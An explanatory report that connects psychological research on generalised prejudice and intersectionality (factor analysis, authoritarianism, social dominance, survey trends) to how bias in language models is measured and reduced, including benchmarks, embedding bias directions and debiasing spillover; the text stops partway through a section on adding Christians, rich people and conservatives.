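# Generalised prejudice, intersectionality and the modelling of bias across social categories

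## Two findings about prejudice and the question they raise for language models

Generalised prejudice is the tendency of people who devalue one social group to devalue others as well. Intersectionality is the idea that belonging to two groups at once, as Black women do, can bring treatment that neither membership would bring alone. Social psychologists developed the first idea over several decades, and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named the second in 1989. Both ideas concern people, but machine learning researchers have since applied them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. If a model shows gender bias, is it likely to show racial and religious bias too? And does its treatment of Black women follow from its treatment of women and of Black people?

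In this report, a social category is a dimension on which people sort one another, such as gender, race, religion or class, and each category contains groups. The perceiver is the person or model that judges, and the target is the person or group being judged.

### Prejudice, stereotype, discrimination and bias

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like. Prejudice is a negative evaluation of a group, or of a person because they belong to it. Discrimination is unequal treatment based on group membership. *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a chapter in Noba's online psychology textbook, illustrates all three with Margaret, who is 80 and runs half-marathons. Someone who assumes that Margaret must be frail applies a stereotype. Someone who thinks less of her because they have a low opinion of old people is prejudiced. Friends who leave her out of a holiday because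 they fear she will walk too slowly discriminate against her.

The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the classic definition of ethnic prejudice, "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization", which combines a feeling with a belief. Current usage is wider, and under the definition in *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice*, people can be prejudiced against nerds as well as against African Americans. *The process of racial discrimination* points out that prejudice and discrimination can each occur without the other. A landlord may dislike foreigners and still let flats to them because the law requires it, while a clerk with no ill feeling may apply a rule that excludes them.

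Nobody has a reliable way to measure antipathy in a language model, so researchers define a model's bias by its outputs or by the numbers inside it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) counts a model as unbiased if it gives identical responses to inputs that differ only in the group they indicate. Two loan applications with the same income and debts should get the same answer even if the names suggest different ethnic origins. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) takes a more demanding definition from a survey by Gallegos and colleagues, under which a difference in treatment or outcome counts as bias only if it arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. The survey also separates representational harms, such as stereotyped text, from allocation harms, such as unequal access to jobs or loans. These correspond roughly to stereotype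 and discrimination in people.

In practice, a bias score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. One item in the BBQ benchmark describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "Not answerable", and a model that regularly picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. Another version of the item adds that the man has more experience and that the woman has bad reviews. The correct answer is then the man, and a model that still picks the woman is following the stereotype despite the evidence.

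StereoSet, another benchmark, compares the probabilities a model gives to different sentences. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", a model can give a higher probability to "He doesn't speak English" or to "He went to college and is a teacher". *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) computes the stereotype score as the percentage of items on which the model favours the stereotyped sentence. A score of 100 means that it always does, and 50 means that it has no preference overall. A model with strong stereotypes about some groups and reversed ones about others could also score 50.

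### The two findings

People who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others, though there are many exceptions. If a colleague speaks with contempt about immigrants, you would probably guess that they also have a low opinion of gay people, even if you have never heard them mention gay people, and on average you would be right. Robin Bergh, a psychologist at Uppsala University writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, calls this a "package deal" of biases. He writes that people who are anti-Semitic also tend to be anti-Muslim, and to derogate people who are old, overweight, gay or Black. *Political conservatism increasingly linked to generalized prejudice in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the psychologists Gordon Hodson and Hanna Puffer analysed surveys from five American presidential election years, with nearly 22,000 respondents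 in all. Respondents rated Black people, illegal immigrants, gay people and feminists on a scale from 0 to 100. In every year, those who rated one group negatively tended to rate the others negatively too, and the average correlation rose from about 0.30 in 2004 to about 0.43 in 2020.

The other finding concerns the people being judged. People can ascribe a trait to a combined group but to neither of its constituent groups, and such a trait is called an emergent stereotype. For example, Americans stereotypically associate hair weaves with African American women, but not with African Americans in general or women in general, so someone who knew only the stereotypes of the two larger groups could not predict this one. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (Cheng, Kim and Liu, 2022) takes this example from psychological research on stereotypes. Psychologists compare such cases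 with an additive prediction, in which the effect for the combined group equals the sum of the separate effects for the two groups. If the actual effect is larger or smaller than that sum, they call the difference an interaction.

### Correlation, embeddings and angles

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. For example, four people might rate how coldly they feel towards two groups on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80 for immigrants and, in the same order, 40, 20, 80 and 60 for gay people. Both averages are 50. To calculate the correlation, we subtract the average from each score, multiply each person's two differences, and add the products. Each product is 300, so the total is 1,200. The squared differences add up to 2,000 for each group, and the correlation is 1,200 divided by 2,000, or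 0.6.

Adding 10 points to everybody's coldness towards immigrants would not change the 0.6, because a correlation depends on where people stand relative to the average, not on how high the average is. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that goes along with the other. For Hodson and Puffer's 0.43, that share is about 18%, double the 9% from 2004, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

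Language software works on numbers, so it turns each word or passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle, and they can be plotted as a point on paper. If "he" is (5, 4) and "she" is (1, 1), getting from "she" to "he" means moving 4 across and 3 up. That movement, (4, 3), is a direction in the embedding space. Similarly, if "Christian" is (2, 6) and "Muslim" is (2, 1), the religious direction from "Muslim" to "Christian" is (0, 5).

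One pair of words is too noisy with real models, so Chand and colleagues feed a model several contrasting pairs, such as "He is" and "She is". They record the numbers in the model's last layer and average them over each phrase. Within each pair, they subtract one phrase's averages from the other's, then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the bias direction for gender. A category with more than two groups, such as race, may need several independent directions, which together form a bias subspace.

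The cosine measures how nearly two directions point the same way. Multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For (4, 3) and (0, 5), the cosine is (0 + 15) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The sign depends on which word we start from, which is arbitrary. Going from "he" to "she" instead would have given −0.6.

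Both examples gave 0.6 because they use the same calculation. A correlation is the cosine between two lists after subtracting each list's average. But each entry in the survey lists corresponds to a person, while each entry in the embedding lists corresponds to a coordinate inside one piece of software. We therefore can't infer from a cosine of 0.6 between a gender direction and a religious direction alone whether people who are more sexist are also more hostile to Muslims.

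The angle between two bias directions affects what happens when somebody tries to remove one of the biases. Debiasing means changing a model, its inputs or its representations to reduce a measured bias. A common method subtracts from every embedding the part that lies along the bias direction. In the toy example, doing this for gender also shrinks the difference between "Christian" and "Muslim" from length 5 to length 4. That difference would have kept its full length if it were at a right angle to the gender direction. A smaller difference between embeddings may not make the output fairer. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found poor correlation between bias measured inside a model and bias in the tasks it performs.

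### The question in 2022 and what depends on it

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, observed that their field usually treated gender, racial and religious bias as independent problems. They cited generalised prejudice as a reason to doubt this. If people who devalue ethnic minorities are also likely to devalue women and gay people, biases in language software might be correlated too, so they tested whether reducing one bias changes the others. They also compared the angles between bias subspaces and took a smaller angle as a sign that two biases are "more correlated", but the arithmetic above does not justify inferring correlation from coordinates.

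A few months later Cheng, Kim and Liu considered bias toward people who belong to two groups at once. If biases combined in a simple way, they reasoned, one could find the bias subspace for Black women by summing or averaging the subspaces for race and gender. They drew on intersectionality to argue that more than a sum is needed. They also cited generalised prejudice in support, which is odd, because the correlations behind it concern differences between perceivers and don't show how a perceiver combines race and gender when judging one person.

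In practice, the question is whether developers can measure and reduce bias one category at a time. Most of the tools are designed as if they can. BBQ has a separate set of questions for each of nine categories, though it adds two sets that combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status. Inspect Evals offers BBQ as a ready-made test, and Anthropic's published safety evaluations include a section on it. If biases rise and fall together, working one category at a time is inefficient but harmless, and reducing gender bias may also reduce religious bias. But if reducing one bias increases another, a developer who tests only the category they are working on will release the model without detecting the increase.

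Separate tests for gender and race can miss bias against groups defined by both. For example, a hiring model might recommend 40% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of white women and 40% of white men, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The average is 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. The model therefore passes both tests, even though it recommends Black women a third less often than Black men.

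Training a model against one bias can reduce or worsen others, an effect researchers call spillover. Chand and colleagues ran 160 debiasing experiments on ten models, each aimed at one of four kinds of bias, and scored every result on all four. The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while 31.5% of the checks on untargeted biases came out significantly worse. Their score multiplies freedom from stereotypes by the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones, so some of the decline may be lost competence rather than increased bias. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models against gender bias and saw better results in most categories overall, but all three did worse on physical appearance when questions gave too little information to answer. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), training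 against only gender and racial bias also improved scores for other categories, including religion and nationality. All the models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026.

### Differences among perceivers, differences among targets

Generalised prejudice is a pattern across perceivers, in which people who judge one group harshly tend to judge others harshly too. An interaction concerns the targets, and describes how the judgement of a combined group relates to the judgements of its parts. Either can occur without the other. The invented figures below show how many points each perceiver takes off a job candidate compared with an otherwise identical white man.

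| Perceiver | White woman | Black man | Sum of the two | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Office A, Bob | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Office A, Cem | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Office B, Dot | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Office B, Eli | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Office B, Fay | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

In office A, the penalties for gender and race correlate perfectly, so perceivers who deduct more for one also deduct more for the other, but each perceiver's penalty for a Black woman is exactly the sum of the two. In office B, the two penalties are uncorrelated, but every perceiver deducts three points more from a Black woman than the sum predicts. A single language model corresponds to one row of such a table, which is enough to look for an interaction between gender and race. Measuring a correlation between prejudices requires many rows, and therefore many models or many versions of one model.

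## Why prejudice against one group predicts prejudice against others

Definitions of generalised prejudice differ in breadth. A dissertation, *The dimensional structure of prejudice*, defines it as the general tendency to devalue any kind of target group, whatever the group's characteristics or status. *What makes some persons more prejudiced than others?*, by Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, defines it more narrowly as a tendency to dislike members of outgroups, meaning groups the perceiver does not belong to. The broader definition fits the evidence better. Bergh's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) points out that racist women are typically also sexist towards other women, who are members of their own group.

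### From ethnocentrism to generalised prejudice

In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford looked for the roots of prejudice in personality, partly because sociological explanations of the Holocaust seemed to have failed. They called hostility towards many groups other than one's own ethnocentrism. Drawing on psychoanalysis, they argued that people repress inner conflicts and project them onto groups too weak to retaliate. Cunningham, Nezlek and Banaji recount in *Implicit and Explicit Ethnocentrism* (2004) that this explanation fell out of favour because its measures were weak and nobody could observe the unconscious processes directly. Later studies still repeatedly found the correlations between prejudices.

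In 1946 Eugene Hartley asked people about a list of groups that included the invented "Pireneans" and "Wallonians". Attitudes towards the invented groups correlated strongly with attitudes towards the real ones. Respondents could not have had bad experiences with groups that did not exist, so any dislike of them must have come from the respondents themselves. It may have reflected a general hostility to strangers, or only a habit of giving low marks on questionnaires.

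Gordon Allport made the personality view famous in 1954 in *The Nature of Prejudice*. He wrote that prejudice is often "lockstitched into the very fabric of personality" and that changing it would require altering the whole pattern of a life. In 1985 Bierly described prejudice towards contemporary outgroups as a generalised attitude, and psychologists now mostly use the term "generalised prejudice" where Adorno's group used "ethnocentrism". "Ethnocentrism" suits prejudice against foreigners and religious minorities but fits badly when the targets are women or old people, who may be members of the perceiver's own family.

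### How factor analysis works

A survey of attitudes towards four groups produces six pairwise correlations, and a survey covering ten groups produces 45. Factor analysis condenses these correlations by testing whether a common factor, a single variable not measured directly, could account for all of them.

Suppose many people rate how coldly they feel towards immigrants, gay people, disabled people and women, and every pair of ratings correlates at 0.45. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If we rescale each rating to have a variance of 1, the total variance of the four ratings is 4.

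Next we look for the single score that captures as much of this variance as possible. All the correlations are equal, so no rating deserves more weight than another, and the best score is simply a sum of all four. The variance of a sum consists of the variances of its parts plus the correlation of every part with every other part. The four variances contribute 4. Each rating also pairs with three others, which makes 12 entries of 0.45, or 5.4, and the total is 9.4. Since adding up more ratings would always give a bigger number, the method requires that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each of our four ratings therefore gets a weight of one half, which divides the variance by four and leaves 2.35. With k ratings that all correlate at r, the general formula is:

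variance of the first component = 1 + (k − 1) × r = 1 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.35

This score is the first principal component, which has an eigenvalue of 2.35 out of a total of 4 and so accounts for 59% of the variance. The other 41% is split equally among three further components, each with an eigenvalue of 0.55.

Any two of these ratings share only about 20% of their variance (0.45 squared), so knowing people's attitudes to immigrants would explain only about 20% of the variation in their attitudes to gay people. The 59% is higher because it measures how well a mixture of all four ratings reproduces those same four ratings, so it doesn't show that people's prejudices are mostly the same thing. Even four unrelated ratings would give a first component with 25% of the variance.

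Factor analysis in the strict sense gives a third number. It treats each rating as the sum of a part due to a common factor and a part specific to that rating, and assumes that only the common parts correlate. A rating's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If each rating has a loading of 0.67, any two of them will correlate at 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45. The square of the loading, 45%, is the share of the variance in each rating that the common factor explains. The remaining 55% is either specific to the group being rated or measurement error.

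The percentage for the first component also depends on how many groups the survey covers, even if the correlations stay the same:

| Number of ratings | First component if all pairs correlate at 0.45 | First component if no pair correlates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 25% |
| 8 | 52% | 13% |
| 20 | 48% | 5% |

In 2003 the Swedish psychologists Bo Ekehammar and Nazar Akrami reported that one factor accounted for 50 to 60% of the variance in several kinds of prejudice, a figure that machine learning researchers later took up. If that factor is read as the first component of four scales, the average correlation between two prejudices was 0.33 to 0.47, and a pair with that correlation shares 11 to 22% of its variance. With eight scales, the average correlation would be 0.43 to 0.54 and the shared variance 18 to 29%. Both readings imply a real common tendency, but someone who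 knows one of a person's prejudices will still often guess wrong about another.

### The common part and the specific part

The calculation so far only summarises correlations. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers first state which factors they think exist, then check how far the correlations implied by that model differ from those in the data. The RMSEA is a common index of this misfit. It is 0 for a perfect model, and by convention values up to about 0.05 count as good.

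Bäckström and colleagues studied 456 students aged 16 to 20 at three Swedish high schools. They began with six scales, two each for prejudice against immigrants, women and people with impaired development. One scale in each pair measured "classical" prejudice, which is openly hostile. The other measured "modern" prejudice, such as denying that the group has any special problems or complaining that one hears too much about them.

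A model that treated the six prejudices as unrelated fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.167. Adding one general factor reduced this to 0.092, which is still not good. Allowing the two scales about the same group to share something beyond the general factor reduced it to 0.051, and adding factors for the modern and classical styles of question reduced it only a little further, to 0.044. The students therefore had a general tendency towards prejudice, but they also had attitudes to particular groups that this tendency could not explain. Once the model included the general factor, the remaining link between the two scales was 0.57 for immigrants and only 0.10 for women, which suggests that a good deal of the racism was specific to that prejudice but little of the sexism was.

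When the researchers added scales on homosexuality, attitudes to gay men loaded at 0.77 on the general factor and attitudes to lesbians at 0.59. The factor therefore explained 59% of the variance in attitudes to gay men but 35% in attitudes to lesbians, even though the two groups differ only in gender.

The best predictor of the general factor was social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others, with a coefficient of 0.83. Empathy had a coefficient of −0.33, so students who found it easier to put themselves in another person's place scored lower. Bäckström and Björklund (2007), in *Structural Modeling of Generalized Prejudice*, again found a general factor and obtained very similar results from two samples, one surveyed on paper and the other online.

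*Generalized Prejudice: Common and Specific Components* (Akrami, Ekehammar and Bergh, 2011) distinguishes what prejudices against different groups have in common from what is specific to each. In Germany, Andreas Zick and colleagues (2008) call the common part group-focused enmity. They theorise that it is a syndrome of prejudices held together by the belief that groups differ in worth, and they tested this in several surveys, including a panel that questioned the same people more than once.

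The general and specific parts of prejudice seem to have different origins. *The dimensional structure of prejudice* found that children resemble their parents more in generalised prejudice than in their attitudes to particular groups. Those specific attitudes depended more on circumstances, and the public rated negatively the same groups that television news portrayed negatively. The exact structure of prejudice also varied between societies. *Generalized and specific components of prejudice*, which uses survey data from 4,629 New Zealanders, also separates the two parts and examines which of them can be predicted from friendships with members of other groups, feelings of threat and the make-up of the neighbourhood. If the two parts have different origins, a campaign that corrects false beliefs about refugees could change people's specific attitude to refugees without changing their general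 tendency towards prejudice.

A general factor also places everyone on one line from less to more prejudiced. *Comparing a variable centered and person centered approach* tested this with two methods. Factor analysis, which groups the scales, found several strongly overlapping dimensions of prejudice. Latent class analysis, which groups the people, found five patterns of prejudice that could not be ranked from less to more prejudiced. Two people can therefore have the same score on a general factor but dislike different groups.

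A good fit also does not show what causes the correlations. The same six correlations of 0.45 would appear if one trait produced all four prejudices, or if people learned all four from the same parents or the same political party. In *Generalized Prejudice*, Bergh and Brandt (2022) write that researchers have documented these patterns better than they have explained them, and they want researchers to focus more on how prejudice spreads from group to group and less on fixed factors.

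### Prejudice or a habit of answering

Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. If agreement always counts as prejudice, these people will appear prejudiced against every group. Critics raised this objection to *The Authoritarian Personality* in the 1950s, because its prejudice scales consisted of statements that a prejudiced person would agree with. More recently, Jaeger (2023), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, warns that correlations between self-reported attitudes may be too high because the measures share a method, or because people who want to appear moral adjust all their answers.

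We can work out how strong a habit of agreeing would have to be to produce a correlation of 0.45 on its own. Suppose that attitudes to immigrants and to gay people are unrelated, and that each survey score is the attitude plus the respondent's habit of agreeing. The correlation between the two scores is then the variance of the habit divided by the variance of habit and attitude together. For that to equal 0.45, the habit would need 82% as much variance as the attitudes. People would have to differ in their readiness to agree nearly as much as they differ in what they think of immigrants. This seems unlikely, though a weaker habit could still inflate a real correlation.

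The Swedish student data partly test whether a habit of agreeing with survey statements explains the correlation between prejudices. High scores meant more prejudice on the racism and sexism scales but less on the scale about impaired development, which the researchers reversed before the analysis. A student who agreed with everything would therefore have tended to look hostile to immigrants and friendly to disabled people. This habit would have weakened the correlation between those two prejudices, but the general factor still appeared.

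Another possibility is that everyone is about equally prejudiced but some people hide it better. Bäckström and colleagues therefore included a scale of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light. If concealment produced the common factor, students who scored high on this scale should have reported clearly less prejudice. The coefficient for social desirability was slightly positive, at 0.15, in a model that also contained social dominance and empathy, and almost zero without social dominance. Because the scale is also a questionnaire, it may miss people who are good at hiding their efforts to look good.

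Cunningham and colleagues used the Implicit Association Test, which does not ask for opinions. Participants sort words and names as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, White names share a key with good words and Black names with bad words, and the other round reverses the pairings. In their first study, of 113 White American undergraduates, responses averaged 805 milliseconds with the first arrangement and 965 with the second. The researchers take this difference as a sign of an automatic preference for White people, and they use each participant's own difference as that person's score.

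The second study analysed 179 White, non-Jewish American students, who took five reaction-time tests comparing Black and White, gay and straight, poor and rich, Jewish and Christian, and foreign and American. They also filled in five questionnaires about the same kinds of prejudice. The average score on each questionnaire was at or below the midpoint of the six-point scale, but the answers still formed a strong common factor, with loadings from 0.65 to 0.89. The reaction-time tests formed a separate and much weaker factor, with loadings from 0.47 to 0.57. Two tests with loadings of 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.25 and share about 6% of their variance. Some of this weakness is probably noise, because the tests are imprecise. In the first study, correcting for measurement error raised the correlation between automatic and stated attitudes to Black people from 0.15 to 0.37.

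Reaction times have a similar problem. Someone who is slow to adapt when the keys change could get a large difference on all five tests without being prejudiced. The correlation of 0.47 between the two factors is more telling, because slowness at a sorting task would not obviously make people endorse anti-Semitic statements, nor would a habit of agreeing with statements obviously slow them down at sorting names. Models that treated the two factors as identical or as unrelated both fitted significantly worse. The correlation supports a shared tendency, but it doesn't show that the two methods measure the same thing, since it leaves 78% of the variance in each factor unexplained by the other.

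Once the researchers accounted for the general factors, the two kinds of measure were almost unrelated. For example, a student's stated attitude to poor people did not help to predict that student's reaction times for poor people. The only exception was attitudes to gay people, where the link was small.

Another objection is that the answers, even if sincere, may not show prejudice in particular, because some people may simply dislike people in general. Testing this requires asking about groups that are not marginalised, since a misanthrope should dislike those as well. The objection is partly right, since research of this kind has, according to Jaeger, found some evidence of a general negativity component, along with somewhat distinct prejudices against different types of group.

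Jaeger's data allow a rough check on how far it goes. The European Values Survey of 2008 showed people a list of 15 groups and asked which they would not like to have as neighbours, and Jaeger used the answers of 56,759 people in 46 countries. Ten of the groups were marginalised, such as immigrants, Jews and people with AIDS. The other five were large families, Christians, heavy drinkers, and left-wing and right-wing extremists. McDonald's omega, an estimate of how much of a total score reflects what its items have in common, was 0.84 for both the ten groups and all 15. Omega normally rises as a list gets longer, so the five extra groups must have had less in common with the rest. If all the items in a list correlated equally, these values would imply an average correlation of about 0.34 among the ten groups and 0.26 among the 15. If the correlations arose only because some people tick more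 boxes than others, they would have been the same in both lists. Part of the drop may have occurred because boxes that hardly anyone ticks can't correlate strongly with boxes that many people tick.

Jaeger also cites a 2019 study by Jackson, in which people who assigned animals less moral worth had more negative attitudes towards many human groups. The association was particularly strong for marginalised groups such as Muslims and disabled people, which would not be the case if these people disliked everybody equally.

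### The American trend from 2004 to 2020

In a survey analysis of the United States, *The Evolving Nature of Generalized Prejudice Toward Marginalized Groups in the United States* (*Social Psychological and Personality Science*), Hodson and Puffer found that the average correlation among four attitudes rose from 0.30 in 2004 to 0.43 in 2020. At those averages, the first component would account for about 48% of the variance in 2004 and 57% in 2020. This rise is evidence against explaining generalised prejudice by stable personality alone, since its strength should then hardly change within a generation. Americans did not necessarily become more prejudiced, because correlations can rise while average hostility falls.

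As the prejudices became more strongly correlated overall, the pattern of the correlations also changed. Dolan reports that a single-factor model fitted the 2004 and 2008 data well, but not the data from 2012 onwards. In the later data, attitudes to gay people and to feminists were more closely linked than the common factor could explain, as were attitudes to Black people and to illegal immigrants.

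The largest change was in the correlation between generalised prejudice and conservatism, which rose from about 0.40 in 2004 and 2008 to about 0.70 in 2016 and 2020, increasing their shared variance from 16% to 49%. Generalised prejudice's correlations with age, sex and education stayed much the same. Boing Boing's *Study bigots who hate one marginalized group increasingly hate all of them* (2025) quotes Hodson and Puffer as writing that conservatism and generalised prejudice are "approaching statistical redundancy". The best-fitting model for 2020 treated conservatism as a fifth indicator of the common factor, alongside the four attitudes.

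Hodson and Puffer suggest that political polarisation explains this change, as people bring their attitudes to social groups into line with those of their political side. A habit of giving low ratings is a poor explanation, because the habit would have had to grow over 16 years and become more common among conservatives in particular. Hodson regards generalised prejudice as evidence that some of a person's prejudices come from their character, but character is not a good explanation for such a fast change either.

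The choice of groups makes it hard to conclude more. Feminists belong to a political movement as well as being a target of prejudice, and illegal immigration was a central issue in the 2016 presidential campaign. Someone who rated both groups coldly in 2020 may have been expressing contempt for marginalised people, opposition to the other party, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to ask about groups that liberals tend to dislike.

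## Where generalised prejudice divides or reverses

Prejudice appears more or less general depending on which groups a survey covers. Psychologists have mostly asked about groups with little power, such as immigrants, disabled people and ethnic minorities, and attitudes to these groups correlate positively. When researchers added criminals and protesters, general prejudice divided into three partly separate kinds. When they added Christians and rich people, some of the correlations were negative.

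### Authoritarianism, social dominance and the dual-process model

Scores on two short questionnaires predict much of the variation in prejudice. One measures right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which combines submission to authority, harshness towards rule-breakers and attachment to convention. The other measures social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for ranked groups that best predicted general prejudice among the Swedish students. Crawford (2015), in *The Balanced Ideological Antipathy Model*, used an authoritarianism item about the country needing "a tough, harsh dose of law and order" and the social dominance item "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Both questionnaires balance such statements with others that express the opposite view, so agreeing with everything doesn't raise the score.

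In 2001 John Duckitt of the University of Auckland proposed the dual-process model, in which RWA and SDO have different origins and targets. Many psychologists had assumed that both produced hostility to outgroups in general. In Duckitt's model, a punitive upbringing encourages conformity, and conformists tend to see the world as dangerous. They therefore care a great deal about order and security, so they score high on RWA and dislike groups that seem to threaten that order. An unaffectionate upbringing encourages tough-mindedness. Tough-minded people tend to see the world as a competition that their own group should win, so they score high on SDO and look down on groups of low status.

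*Right Wing Authoritarianism, Social Dominance Orientation and The Dimensions of Generalized Prejudice* (Duckitt and Sibley, 2007) describes an earlier study by Duckitt that contrasted groups seen as threatening, such as drug dealers, with groups that have low status but pose no threat, such as housewives. Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) but not social dominance orientation (SDO) predicted negative attitudes to drug dealers and rock stars. SDO but not RWA predicted negative attitudes to housewives, physically disabled people and people on unemployment benefit.

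Earlier research had missed the difference because it focused on ethnic minorities, who often have low status and seem to many people to threaten the majority's way of life. Both scales predict prejudice against such groups. Among 134 New Zealand students of European descent, Duckitt and Sibley found coefficients of 0.27 for RWA and 0.26 for SDO in predicting attitudes to Asians. For attitudes to Maori, the coefficients were 0.18 and 0.44. Together the two scales explained about 30% of the variance in overall attitudes to three minorities.

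According to *The Relationship between the Brexit Vote and Individual Predictors of Prejudice*, research has found that the effects of RWA and SDO on prejudice are additive, so a person's score on one scale does not change the effect of the other. This finding concerns two attitudes held by the same perceiver and does not show whether that perceiver's reactions to race and gender also add up when the target is a Black woman.

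### Three dimensions among 24 groups

Duckitt and Sibley asked 212 psychology students in Auckland to rate how warmly they felt towards 24 groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model with one common factor fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.22. The first component was still large, with an eigenvalue of 10.12, about what we would expect if every pair of ratings correlated at 0.40. Uniform correlations of that size would give a second eigenvalue of 0.60, but the observed value was 3.37.

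Three factors gave a much clearer picture. The researchers called them prejudice against dangerous, derogated and dissident groups.

| | Dangerous | Derogated | Dissident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Terrorists, violent criminals, drug dealers | Obese people, immigrants, housewives | Protesters, people who criticise authority, feminists |
| Average correlation between two groups in the set | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
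| Warmth lost per extra point of RWA | 4.8 | 1.7 (not significant) | 7.8 |
| Warmth lost per extra point of SDO | 0.9 (not significant) | 3.9 | 2.3 |

This pattern largely fits the dual-process model. Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) predicted coldness towards groups seen as dangerous, and social dominance orientation (SDO) predicted coldness towards derogated groups. Both predicted coldness towards dissidents, who disturb the social order and often challenge inequality as well.

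The dissident factor correlated at 0.56 with the derogated factor and at 0.48 with the dangerous one, but the derogated and dangerous factors correlated at only 0.24. Ratings of single groups correlate even less than the factors do. The averages in the table imply a correlation of about 0.24 × √(0.53 × 0.49), or 0.12, between ratings of a derogated group and a dangerous group. A student's coldness towards obese people would therefore barely predict that student's feelings towards drug dealers.

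If one general factor lay behind all three factors, the correlation between any two of them would be the product of their loadings on it. The squared loading of the dissident factor would then be 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 1.12, which is impossible because a loading here is a correlation and can't exceed 1. With 212 students this may be chance, since a correlation of 0.27 instead of 0.24 would bring the squared loading just below 1. But the general factor would then be practically the same as dislike of dissidents.

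Duckitt and Sibley also calculated that differences between students accounted for 17% of the variance in all the ratings. The other 83% includes differences in the popularity of the groups. The model's baseline ratings were about 65 for derogated groups and 18 for dangerous ones, and nearly everyone feels colder towards terrorists than towards housewives. Such differences don't affect the correlations between prejudices, so the 17% doesn't measure how strongly prejudices correlate.

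The choice of groups produced some of these results. The list included "people who make our society dangerous for others" and "people who disrupt safety and security in our society", which mean nearly the same thing, so their ratings were almost bound to correlate. Most people also wouldn't call a dislike of violent criminals prejudice. Crawford acknowledges a related circularity in research on authoritarianism, where some questionnaire items mention the kinds of groups that researchers then ask about. The derogated set is better evidence, because nothing in the wording connects housewives with obese people or Arabs. But gay people don't fit the theory even there. Their ratings grouped with the derogated set, but RWA predicted them and SDO did not.

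A survey taken at one moment can't show whether authoritarian attitudes lead to prejudice or the reverse. Frank Asbrock, Sibley and Duckitt (2010) therefore followed the same students over time. They found the three dimensions again, and RWA and SDO predicted them in the expected way. Osborne, Satherley and colleagues (2020), in *Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Predict Annual Increases in Generalized Prejudice*, used ten annual surveys of a nationwide random sample and found that both attitudes predicted later rises in prejudice among the ethnic majority. This makes it less likely that RWA and SDO are only by-products of prejudice, although a third influence, such as a political movement, could still change people's general attitudes first and their view of particular groups later.

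The part of the model about people's worldviews has weaker support. In 2013, 171 Brazilian adults answered a similar questionnaire, and the same three dimensions appeared, though a few groups fell under different ones. Environmentalists, for example, were grouped with the derogated groups rather than the dissidents. But believing that the world is dangerous or competitive did not correlate significantly with RWA, SDO or any of the three prejudices.

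### Group membership and power

The old term "ethnocentrism" suggests that prejudiced people favour their own group over all others. In 2016 Bergh, Akrami, Jim Sidanius and Sibley tested this in seven studies, including experiments and two national samples of 9,907 and 4,037 people. Where groups did not differ in power or status, personality did not predict who would favour their own group. Women and overweight people who scored high on generalised prejudice devalued their own group too. Personality predicted prejudice against low-status groups far better than prejudice against high-status ones. The researchers concluded that generalised prejudice, as psychologists have usually measured it, is a tendency to devalue marginalised groups rather than outgroups.

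Pratto's *Social dominance orientation*, a review of research published from 2010 to 2024, found that SDO correlates with prejudice in favour of dominant groups across many cultures, languages and measures of prejudice. The correlation is stronger among members of dominant groups than among those of subordinate groups. Ho, Kteily and colleagues (2025) review three decades of research in *Social dominance orientation* and describe SDO as the motivational basis of inequality between groups.

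Pratto presents evidence that SDO is stable over time. Duckitt and Sibley regard it as a social attitude rather than a personality trait, partly because experiments can shift people's scores. The evidence of stability is compatible with these shifts, because an event that raised everyone's score equally would leave the correlation between earlier and later scores unchanged.

### Adding Christians, rich people and conservatives

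Brandt and Crawford (2020), in *Worldview conflict and prejudice*, point out that the typical target in research on prejudice is a group that is liberal or that liberals champion. Conservatives are usually more prejudiced than liberals in such studies. This may be because conservatives are more hostile to people who differ from them, or because the researchers left out the groups that liberals dislike.

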